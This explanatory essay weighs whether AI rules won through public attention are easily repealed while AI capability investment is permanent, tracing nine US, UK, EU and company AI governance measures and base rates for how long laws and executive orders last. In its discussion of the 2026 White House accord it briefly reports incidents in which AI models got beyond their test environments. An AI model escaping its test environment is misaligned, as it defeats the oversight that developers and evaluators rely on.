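# The asymmetry between reversible AI governance and irreversible AI capability investment

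## What is the argument, and which claims does it rest on?

Public and political attention to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has helped persuade governments and companies to adopt rules constraining the technology, and investors, companies and states to put more money into making it powerful. One argument about AI policy starts from the observation that a later government can repeal the rules, while the computing capacity, trained models and knowledge that this money pays for remain. If the argument is right, drawing attention to AI is worth much less than it seems.

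Two events on January 20, 2025 show the contrast. President Trump's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) revoked 78 presidential actions, including the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The same day, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model under a license that lets anyone copy it and sell products based on it. By September, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A future president could sign Biden's order again, but nobody could collect all the copies of R1.

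The pair illustrates only durability. Tracing R1 to the same burst of attention that produced Biden's order would be hard to justify, and how much investment the warnings about AI caused is a separate and difficult question.

Salience is how much attention and importance the public and policymakers give to advanced AI. It differs from opinion. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing data-center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the US elections of November 2026. Yet the pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both can be true because a person can firmly oppose a data center and still choose a senator for other reasons.

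The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison write in Good Authority (2024) that salience is relative, so voters who start to care more about one issue may care less about another. They attribute these shifts more to events than to messaging. Covid-19 became the top concern of voters worldwide, then economic worries returned as the immediate crisis eased. Small groups who care intensely about one subject can still shape policy while most voters ignore it, so a figure like Buchanan's 1% does not mean that attention to AI has no political effect.

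A governance gain is a law, order, institution, treaty or company commitment that constrains or oversees AI and that attention helped to win. Capability investment is the money, hardware, talent and research devoted to making AI systems more capable. Its results include compute (the computing capacity to train and run models), weights (the learned numbers in a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file) and knowledge of how to train better models.

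The ordinary case for raising salience is simple. Good safety practices already exist, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, and companies and governments fail to apply them because the people who shape AI policy mostly do not believe that the problem exists. On this view awareness comes first and rules follow. Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that the rules will last long enough to pay for what else the attention brings. The doubt can be set out in five steps:

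1. Raising the salience of advanced AI produces both governance gains and capability investment.
2. Later governments can repeal the governance gains.
3. Nobody can undo the results of the capability investment.
4. Lasting effects deserve much more weight than temporary ones.
5. So anyone deciding whether to raise salience should discount its value heavily.

The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. The argument also rests on an unlisted assumption that additional capability investment does harm, at least at the present speed. A reader who thinks faster AI progress is good could accept every premise and conclude that raising salience is well worth doing, because the capability investment is the effect that lasts.

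Nobody seems to have published the five steps together. Writers have published the parts separately, for purposes of their own.

### What "cannot be undone" means

The most useful definition of reversibility comes from *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017). The essay advised the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, on choices such as whether to grow large or ally with a political party. It defines the reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B as 1/C, where C is the direct cost of returning to A. Reversibility falls as C rises, and it is zero when returning is impossible, because C is then infinite. The essay's example is a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which takes far more work to make white again.

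"Direct cost" covers only the switching itself, not what one gives up by switching. For a national park that someone has built over, Schubert and Garfinkel count the cost of demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing back the animals, but not the tax revenue that the displaced businesses would have paid. Similarly, the direct cost of switching off a data center excludes the revenue its owner would lose. Since switching it off is physically easy, a running data center is by this definition much more reversible than its owner's reluctance to close it would suggest. Published weights have close to zero reversibility, because returning to the earlier state would mean finding and deleting every copy.

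There is a catch in carrying the definition over. Schubert and Garfinkel treat reversibility as a benefit, because the movement that makes the decision is also the one that may later want to go back. They call this benefit option value, the expected value of having a choice available. With AI rules, the people who win a rule and the people who can repeal it are usually different, and often opponents. Cheap repeal is then a threat to the winners. (It is still worth something to them if the rule turns out to be a bad one.)

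A later forum post, *Adding important nuances to “preserve option value” arguments*, shifts the question from cost to consequences by asking how much of an action's impact would remain if the people who took it came to regret it and changed their behavior. The answer is always a matter of degree. In the post's example, which concerns salience, a group makes an issue prominent among policymakers because it thinks this is about 60% likely to be good, 20% neutral and 20% bad. The group later decides that the effort was a mistake and stops.

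The group's effect can then shrink in two ways without anyone trying to reverse it. Policymakers may turn to other priorities, or the issue may stay prominent, but only as prominent as it would have become anyway a little later. The author pictures three lines on a graph: salience as it would have risen by default, salience with a sustained push, and salience with a push that stops. The third line starts out level with the second and then drifts back toward the first. The author thinks active reversal, such as telling the people one persuaded why one now regrets it, is less important, because most of the examples that came to mind either seemed unlikely to achieve much or involved things like misleading people.

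Comparing the essay with the post shows that "cannot be undone" covers three claims, which people often treat as one.

One meaning of "irreversible" is that the act cannot be undone. This is true of every act, including DeepSeek's release of R1 and Biden's signing of the order, so nothing about AI policy follows from it.

The argument also rests on the claim that the product cannot be destroyed. R1 and the order do differ in this respect, since Trump ended the order with a signature, while the weights of R1 are on machines around the world. R1 is now a small part of what is in circulation. Alibaba's models, whose weights anyone may download, passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to a company statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

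The remaining claim is that the effect on the course of events does not fade. Counterfactual persistence is the technical name for how long the world stays different from how it would have been without the action. Even a product that cannot be destroyed can have an effect that fades. DeepSeek advertised R1 as performing on par with o1, a model OpenAI already had, and Alibaba's figures make it hard to believe that a world without R1 would have been short of downloadable models by 2026. But Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in the Scientific American article that almost all the 2025 work on training language models by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, might have drawn on R1 in some way. If so, the release changed what other laboratories did, and its effect may have grown at first, whether or not it has since begun to fade.

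The reverse also happens, when someone destroys the product but its effect survives. When the White House revoked Biden's order, it also told two of its policy directors to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. That instruction would have had little point if revocation had automatically undone those actions.

The argument depends on the claim about effects, but most of the obvious evidence, the copied files and the finished buildings, supports only the claim about products.

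### The ratchet

People often compare the asymmetry to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward but not back. Each round of investment advances AI capability irreversibly, while rules can be adopted and later repealed. Schubert and Garfinkel give the reasoning behind this comparison, though they apply it to social movements. If a movement has recurring opportunities to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the chance that it does so on each occasion never falls below some floor *p* above zero, it will almost certainly take the step if it lasts long enough. The chance that it has not taken the step after *n* occasions is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. With a floor of 2%, the probability that it has taken the step is at least about 64% after 50 occasions and 98% after 200.

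The result depends on the chance of taking the step staying above some fixed minimum, greater than zero, on every occasion. If each refusal makes the next one easier, for instance because a norm or a treaty takes hold, that chance can fall toward zero and the step may never be taken.

The ratchet, the idea that capability never goes back, complicates the argument it usually illustrates. If some company or state was almost certain to make a given investment eventually, a campaign that prompted it earlier only brought it forward by a few years, even though the resulting product is permanent. The ratchet is therefore also a reason to think that no single push has a permanent effect.

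### What would defeat each premise

Holden Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes a plausible mechanism for the claim that salience feeds investment. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend absorbs only the first idea, which is easier to grasp, and rushes off to make sure that the right people build AI first. Karnofsky reports having seen this happen in several significant instances, without giving examples. He worries most about governments, whose national security officials tend to think in terms of staying ahead of other countries. The essay comes closest to the whole argument when it mentions the view that raising awareness of AI's dangers has so far done more harm than good by increasing investment, a view Karnofsky disagrees with.

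Identifying a mechanism does not show how large its effect was. The premise would fail if investors responded almost entirely to products and profits, so that investment would have been much the same without the warnings. It would also fail if attention produced no rules, or if attention now mostly held investment back. The November 2026 ballots are a small piece of evidence for that last possibility. By Mills's account, voters approved 27 local measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. These votes may not reduce total investment, because developers could build elsewhere.

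Few would dispute that a later government can repeal an executive order, but the argument requires that later governments actually reverse governance gains, and fairly soon. It therefore depends on repeal risk, the chance per year that someone revokes a gain, weakens it or leaves it unenforced. At a steady 5% a year, a rule has a 60% chance of lasting ten years; at 30%, the chance is under 3%. Evidence that most AI rules survive changes of government, or that their replacements keep most of their substance, would defeat this premise. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* gives a reason to expect a higher risk. In 2023, advocates could frame AI safety to suit each listener, but it has since acquired a reputation as Biden-era technology regulation, and a rule associated with one party is an obvious target for the other.

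*The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, is the closest published work to the premise that investment is permanent. The ways it identifies include the spread of hardware, continued algorithmic progress (better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability) and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. The premise would be weaker if evidence showed that chips wear out quickly, that old models stop mattering, or that the same capability would have arrived at nearly the same time anyway. Even if the premise holds, it can support the opposite conclusion. If restraint becomes harder every year, attention is worth more this year than later, and the sensible response may be to raise salience quickly, while rules can still have an effect.

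The claim about weight is the most ambiguous of the four. It may mean only that an effect lasting twenty years does more than an equal effect lasting two. That is true, but adding up the effects year by year already accounts for duration, so a further discount for impermanence would count it twice. Or it may mean that an irreversible effect deserves extra weight on top of its duration, because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. Schubert and Garfinkel put limits on this stronger reading. Reversibility does not matter if one is certain how valuable each option is or has no way of learning more, and a large enough difference in expected value can outweigh it in any case. The extra weight applies when people are unsure now and expect to know better later.

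Holding back has downsides too. The forum post *Adding important nuances to “preserve option value” arguments* points out that delay can beat acting now only if one expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more valuable, and that a missed policy window may not reopen. A campaigner who stays quiet to keep options open may therefore lose the chance to win a rule.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still too strong, because "heavily" is a claim about size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign wins a rule that does 10 units of good a year until a new government repeals it after four years, for a total of 40. The campaign also attracts investment that does 5 units of harm a year. If that harm continues for twenty years, it comes to 100, and the campaign was a bad idea. If the same investment would have arrived two years later without the campaign,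 only 10 units of harm are attributable to the campaign, and it was a good idea, even though the chips, the weights and the repealed rule are the same in both cases.

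## What has happened to the AI rules and institutions won since 2023?

Six of nine prominent AI governance gains from 2023 to 2025 still exist, four of them in altered form. Lawmakers replaced another with a different statute, and a later government repealed the other two outright. Trump's revocation of Biden's order is the usual example of how quickly AI rules can disappear. The last three rows of the table are gains from 2026, which are too new to show much about durability.

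| Governance gain | Legal form and date | What changed, and who changed it | What operates in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI safety | Executive order, October 2023 | Repealed by President Trump, January 2025 | Not the duties on developers; some duties on federal agencies continue under a 2025 memo |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department, November 2023 | Renamed and re-tasked by the Trump administration, June 2025 | The office, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
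| UK AI Safety Institute | Government body, November 2023 | Renamed and re-tasked by the Labour government, February 2025 | The body, as the AI Security Institute |
| US chip diffusion rule | Commerce Department regulation, January 2025 | Repealed by the Trump administration, May 2025 | None of it; older chip export controls continue |
| Colorado AI Act | State law, May 2024 | Delayed, then replaced by the legislature, May 2026 | Nothing yet; the new law starts in January 2027 |
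| California's SB 53 | State law, September 2025 | Unchanged | All of it, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, December 2025 | Unchanged, apart from amendments agreed at signing | Nothing yet; it starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation, August 2024 | Partly delayed by the EU | Bans on some uses, duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers |
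| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Company policy, September 2023 | Diluted by Anthropic, February 2026 | The policy, without the unilateral commitment |
| Trump's order on advanced AI | Executive order, June 2026 | None | Voluntary testing before release |
| Illinois law on advanced models | State law, 2026 | None | On the statute book |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments, September 2026 | Deadlines added in December | First deadlines fall on December 31 |

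The diffusion rule and the original Colorado act ended before they took effect, and New York's law has yet to take effect. Companies may have prepared for these rules, but losing a rule that never applied is a smaller loss than losing one already in force.

### What ended and what carried on

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of private industry. The reporting requirement was the order's main demand on AI developers, and it ended when the order was revoked.

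The instructions to federal agencies fared better. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI with its own, which kept the requirement to appoint a chief AI officer and extra safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Technical guidance commissioned under the order, such as a guide to the risks of generative AI, also remained available because, once published, it didn't depend on the order.

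The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, but neither closed the institute its political opponents had founded. The British one became the AI Security Institute and gave up work on bias to concentrate on matters such as cyberattacks and weapons. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a similar emphasis on national security and a brief to help American companies compete.

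Of the nine, the chip diffusion rule is the closest to a clean repeal. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, and it would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with another AI law on May 14, 2026. The 2024 act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment. It required companies to run risk-management programs, conduct annual impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Industry objected, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations. The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. The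 law firm Pillsbury reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the act in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

The new law is weaker in some ways and broader in others. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Mintz, lists five core components, which don't include the annual assessments or the risk-management programs. Companies must still tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain how AI contributed, how to correct wrong information and how to ask for human review.

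Colorado's law now covers a wider range of technology, and it can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the AI output materially influenced it. But the legislature also added nine categories of exclusions, including scheduling, fraud prevention and marketing. The law keeps many of the consumer rights won earlier but seems to have dropped the requirement that companies audit themselves every year. These changes have little bearing on the most advanced models, because the law was about unfair decisions rather than catastrophes.

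California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish or maintain plans for preventing disasters, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and to report serious incidents. New York's governor weakened the bill somewhat before signing it by insisting on amendments that brought it closer to California's. Neither state has repealed its law.

State AI laws survived a direct threat from Washington. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold grants from states that had them. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. The Justice Department had,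 however, joined xAI's case against Colorado, and the state rewrote its law a few weeks later. Still, the same story reported that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal one. A bipartisan draft bill from two House members in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Had it passed, a federal law with a similar purpose would have replaced much of California's and New York's laws. This would count as two losses in a tally of repeals, even though developers might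 have faced much the same duties as before.

In 2026 the EU gained new power over the most advanced AI models and gave companies more time to comply with rules on ordinary uses of AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), restrict their availability in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies were due to meet the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, that same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the deadline to as late as December 2027. A delay can give lawmakers time to replace a law before it applies to anyone. This happened in Colorado, where the law had already been delayed when xAI sued.

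Anthropic's commitment is the only case that involved no government. In 2023 the company published a policy that it would pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it withdrew the commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic still issues risk reports under the policy, including one in August 2026. Supporters of such policies had hoped that other companies, and then governments, would adopt similar terms. Political will to slow AI fell well short of what this required, and a company that pauses alone loses ground to those that continue. The withdrawn commitment was the only one of the nine gains that promised a halt to building more powerful models, so its loss probably matters more than its informal status suggests.

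### Did a change of government cause the reversals?

Classed by the most serious thing that happened to each, the nine comprise two outright repeals, one replacement, one dilution, one delay, two renamings and two laws that nobody has changed since they were adopted. (Colorado delayed its act before replacing it, so there were two delays in all.)

Four of the seven changes (both repeals and both renamings) came after a change of governing party. The second Trump administration made three of them. The fourth was in Britain, where the Labour government that took office in July 2024 renamed a body the Conservatives had founded but kept it running.

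The other changes all came under pressure from companies, or from competition between them, and a change of party explains none of them. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature in Colorado when the state passed, delayed and replaced its act. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission when the AI Act became law and when the Commission proposed the delay. Anthropic changed its own policy.

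Biden's order and the diffusion rule fit the usual version of the asymmetry argument, in which a rule is safe until the next election and then disappears. Elsewhere, the threat came in ordinary years from people already in office, including some who had helped make the rule. Winning elections therefore protects a rule less than its supporters might hope, though losing one leads to repeal less often than the fate of Biden's order suggests.

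### The partisan reaction to the 2023 order

Some critics of AI safety advocacy think its supporters are partly to blame for this. In 2023 they took technical proposals to the people in power, who were Democrats. The Biden administration adopted some of them, and on this account that was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly neutral politically. Using an executive order made things worse, because it needed no votes in Congress and so no Republican had gone on record supporting it. Leicht's point about AI safety's reputation as Biden-era regulation is a version of the same claim.

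There is good evidence that the association mattered. The 2024 Republican platform specifically promised to repeal the AI order, so the order was a target in its own right when Trump made 78 revocations on his first day.

Republican opposition may have been broad but weak. People who dealt with Republican staff in 2025 describe a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. They did not find hostility to reducing catastrophic risks, and thought many staffers were waiting to learn the administration's position. If they are right, the opposition should fade once the subject is no longer associated with Biden.

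Much of what followed fits the reply. The Illinois bill requires developers of large advanced models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies, and it passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois and describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point. A Republican president has also returned to testing models before release.

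But the reply explains the tone of Republican policy better than its content. Only voluntary measures have come back at the federal level. In June 2026 the administration accepted that government should see dangerous models early, which was close to the purpose of Biden's order, but still refused to make this mandatory. Dislike of Biden cannot explain that refusal, or the order against state laws, most of which Biden had nothing to do with. Most likely, the 2023 order ended sooner because it was linked to one party, but opposition to compulsory federal rules would have existed anyway. Illinois gives some reason to think even that opposition could change.

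Democrats dominated both Colorado and California and passed both states' AI laws, but Colorado's law lasted two years while California's is intact. Who controls the body that can repeal a rule seems to matter more than who passed it, and Republicans control neither legislature.

### Movement toward rules in 2026

In February 2026 the official US position on AI was still the one Vice President Vance had set out in Paris a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, approvingly recalled Vance's effort to move the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

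On June 2 Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine advanced models before releasing them. The government can have access for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), and the National Security Agency runs classified tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating the most advanced models before release. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), called it "a marked change" from a largely hands-off approach, but noted that the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system.

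Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Outsiders had trouble assessing the new arrangement. In September a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

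*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relates that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda told Politico they wanted a formal framework. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, and the executives considered this improvised oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The comparison with Biden deserves some suspicion, because companies have an interest in predictable rules and in describing the current ones as intolerable. Still, the complaint suggests that repealing a rule leaves the government's power to intervene in place, which the asymmetry argument tends to miss. Alarmed officials can still use that power, with less warning and no agreed procedure, and the regulated companies may then become the ones asking for a rule.

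The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, followed on September 29. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. It calls for controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

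Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is even easier to undo than Biden's order was, because any of the six companies can stop complying without asking anyone.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by then each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.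 Kratsios, who had praised the turn away from safety in February, attended the meeting that settled the dates.

The June order and the accord would probably have appeared in some form even if Biden had never signed anything, so they do not prove that governance gains survive repeal. Biden asked developers for their test results in his 2023 order, Trump ended that, and sixteen months later Trump was asking for early access to the models themselves. But a legal analysis on Mondaq names the arrival of more capable models as the catalyst for the June order. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and Mascellino links part of its wording to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got beyond their test environments.

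A return to oversight is therefore weak evidence of how long the first gain lasted, but it does reduce the harm from a repeal. If events keep pushing governments back toward oversight, that harm is limited to the gap before a successor rule arrives and whatever the successor leaves out. The gap between January 2025 and June 2026 lasted more than sixteen months, and the successor did not require compliance.

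### What the midterms may change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, so Trump will face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) points out that from January Democrats can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees.

The Democrats' win in Congress has had its clearest effect on state AI laws. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judged that it had upended Republican plans to preempt them. That removes, for now, the most serious threat to California's and New York's rules, though Congress could still preempt them as part of a bargain. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue and thinks a federal standard is also possible.

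Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that a strong federal law will pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. In October, before the election, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

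Passing a strong AI law would be harder than the mood suggests. When Hashim wrote, on the morning after the vote, Democrats looked likely to have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which is plausible. But Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong law therefore almost certainly needs Trump's agreement. Hashim thinks electoral defeat and softer opposition from the companies could persuade him, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

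If such a law passed with four Republican votes in the Senate, most people would see it as a Democratic law, and the worry about the 2023 order would apply to it too. But it would be much harder to remove, since repeal would need a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

### How much can nine cases show?

The nine existed for about 17.4 years in total, counting each from its adoption until it ended or until early December 2026, whichever came first. Three of them ended in that time, namely Biden's order, the diffusion rule and the original Colorado act. Dividing three by 17.4 gives a rough repeal rate of 17% a year. If that rate held, a rule would have a 15% chance of lasting ten years.

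The rate depends heavily on what counts as an ending. If Colorado's replacement counts as a continuation, there were two endings, and the rate falls to about 11% a year, with a 31% chance of lasting ten years. If Anthropic's withdrawal and the EU's delay also count as endings, there were five, and the rate rises to about 32%, with a 2% chance of lasting ten years. People could therefore look at the same nine cases and disagree about whether AI rules are fragile or mostly survive.

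Chance adds more doubt than the definitions do. If reversals happened independently and at a steady average rate, three in 17.4 years would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 50% a year. That range is too narrow because the reversals were not independent. The same administration carried out both outright repeals within four months of taking office, so in some respects they are one event.

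The choice of cases is another weakness. All nine are gains that people wrote about, and people are more likely to write about a gain if it is reversed. Less visible gains, such as a technical standard or a reporting channel inside an agency, may have lasted longer, or lapsed, without anyone noticing. The nine are also of very different kinds, and laws generally outlast executive orders, so a single average describes neither well.

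Above all, the record is short, since the oldest of the nine dates from September 2023. The US presidency has changed hands only once in that time, from a Democrat to a Republican, and nobody knows what the next Democratic president would do with Trump's June order or the accord. The next president is not scheduled to take office until January 2029.

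## How long do laws, executive orders and agencies usually last?

Most American laws, executive orders and agencies last much longer than they would at the nine AI gains' rough repeal rate of 17% a year. Researchers have followed thousands of US policies, orders, programs and agencies over decades. Between a fraction of 1% and about 5% of them ended each year, depending on the kind and on what counts as an ending.

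### Close referendums

The longest record comes from US states that put policies to a popular vote. Zach Freitas-Groff, then finishing a doctorate in economics at Stanford, used it to study whether winning such a vote changes which policies are in place decades later (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). Repeal counts alone can't answer that question, because a law can stay in force for a century and still make little difference if the state would have passed it a few years later anyway.

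Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%.

The method, a regression discontinuity, compares proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is similar to one that gets 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have switched their results. If the two groups still differ decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Comparing landslide winners with landslide losers would mislead, because states tend to adopt popular policies eventually, whatever the result of any one vote.

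A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because states had adopted them later. Freitas-Groff estimates this gap, which directly measures counterfactual persistence, at more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

The two percentages also show why the effect of winning fades. At the start, all the winners and none of the losers were in force, a gap of roughly 100 points. By the end of the century, the gap had shrunk by about 60 points, about 20 because winners were repealed or otherwise ended and about 40 because losers passed later. In this record, a victory was more likely to stop mattering because the same policy would have passed later anyway than because of repeal, which is the asymmetry argument's concern.

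Most of the catching up happened in the first few years or decades, and the effect eroded much more slowly after that. Freitas-Groff estimates its half-life at about 50 years, and thinks a policy that passes is probably in force for at least 100 more years, on average, than if it had failed. People who estimate the value of policy campaigns had typically assumed about five extra years.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies survived because they were too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Neither subjective ratings of a policy's impact nor official forecasts of how it would change the budget predicted persistence, and leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the persistence effect larger. The pattern was similar across topics and political leanings, and in smaller samples of foreign referendums and congressional legislation.

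The best explanation seems to be that public interest in a subject peaks around a referendum and then returns to normal. Few people try to repeal a law, or revive a failed proposal, once that interest has faded. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support.

Policies persisted less if they had received more news coverage before the election cycle, directly affected more people, or were of a kind likely to attract more interest after the vote, though Freitas-Groff does not describe the effect as dramatic. Interest in AI policy may not fade as interest in a policy usually does, because each powerful new model gives companies and officials a reason to revisit the rules. Buchanan's polling showed that few people choose a candidate because of AI, but companies that want a rule changed do not need voters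 to be interested. A campaign that wins a rule by making AI prominent may therefore win it under the conditions in which policies persist least.

However, less persistence need not mean more repeal. Continuing attention can narrow the gap between proposals that passed and those that failed, either because the first are repealed or because the second are enacted later. With AI, later enactment is at least as plausible, as the federal return to testing in 2026 suggests. Any single victory or repeal would then matter less.

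Close state referendums also differ from AI legislation in other ways. In a revised version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55% support and found that their persistence after a century was about 25% lower, because popular proposals that fail are more likely to return. Policies that lawmakers can adjust by degrees also seem to persist less. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and votes on taxes showed a similar pattern. AI rules are very easy to adjust, since a legislature can change a threshold, a deadline or an exemption without repealing anything.

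### Executive orders

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that about 74% had never been formally revoked. Commentators usually treat orders as temporary because a president can revoke one with a signature.

The study extends Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which analyzed revocations from 1937 to 2013 and attributed them to politics. According to Thrower, presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. They are more likely to keep an order if the president who issued it faced a Congress at least partly controlled by the other party, because such orders tend to be more moderate.

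Lowande and Poznansky found errors in Thrower's data, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president. After correcting them, they could make most of the main estimates positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by changing which other factors they included. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

The study therefore used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party. Even so, opposing presidents did not revoke more than four in five of the orders.

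Lowande and Poznansky also introduced "outcome immutability", the degree to which a policy's results remain even if a later government revokes the policy. Their clearest example is the surplus military equipment that the federal government passes on to local police. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets from police departments, and banned the distribution of .50-caliber weapons. The departments gave up the equipment within six months. Storage was expensive, so the Defense Department scrapped most of it, and in Michigan the old armored vehicles became targets at a National Guard facility. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received because the recalled vehicles no longer existed.

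To test the idea more widely, the authors sorted orders by what they did. An order counted as having immutable outcomes if it did any of the following:

- released assets or staff that the government could not recover
- physically moved or altered property
- assigned assets or staff to a specific purpose

About 41% of orders qualified. Presidents later revoked 21% of those, compared with 30% of the rest.

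The category is broader than its name suggests. It includes pay raises and the setting aside of public land, which a later president could often change, though not without consequences. It also includes orders that have already been carried out, such as an order to sell a building that has since been sold. Including these orders is part of the paper's argument, since a president gains little by revoking them. But it means that the difference between 21% and 30% reflects both orders that are hard to reverse and orders that there is no point in reversing.

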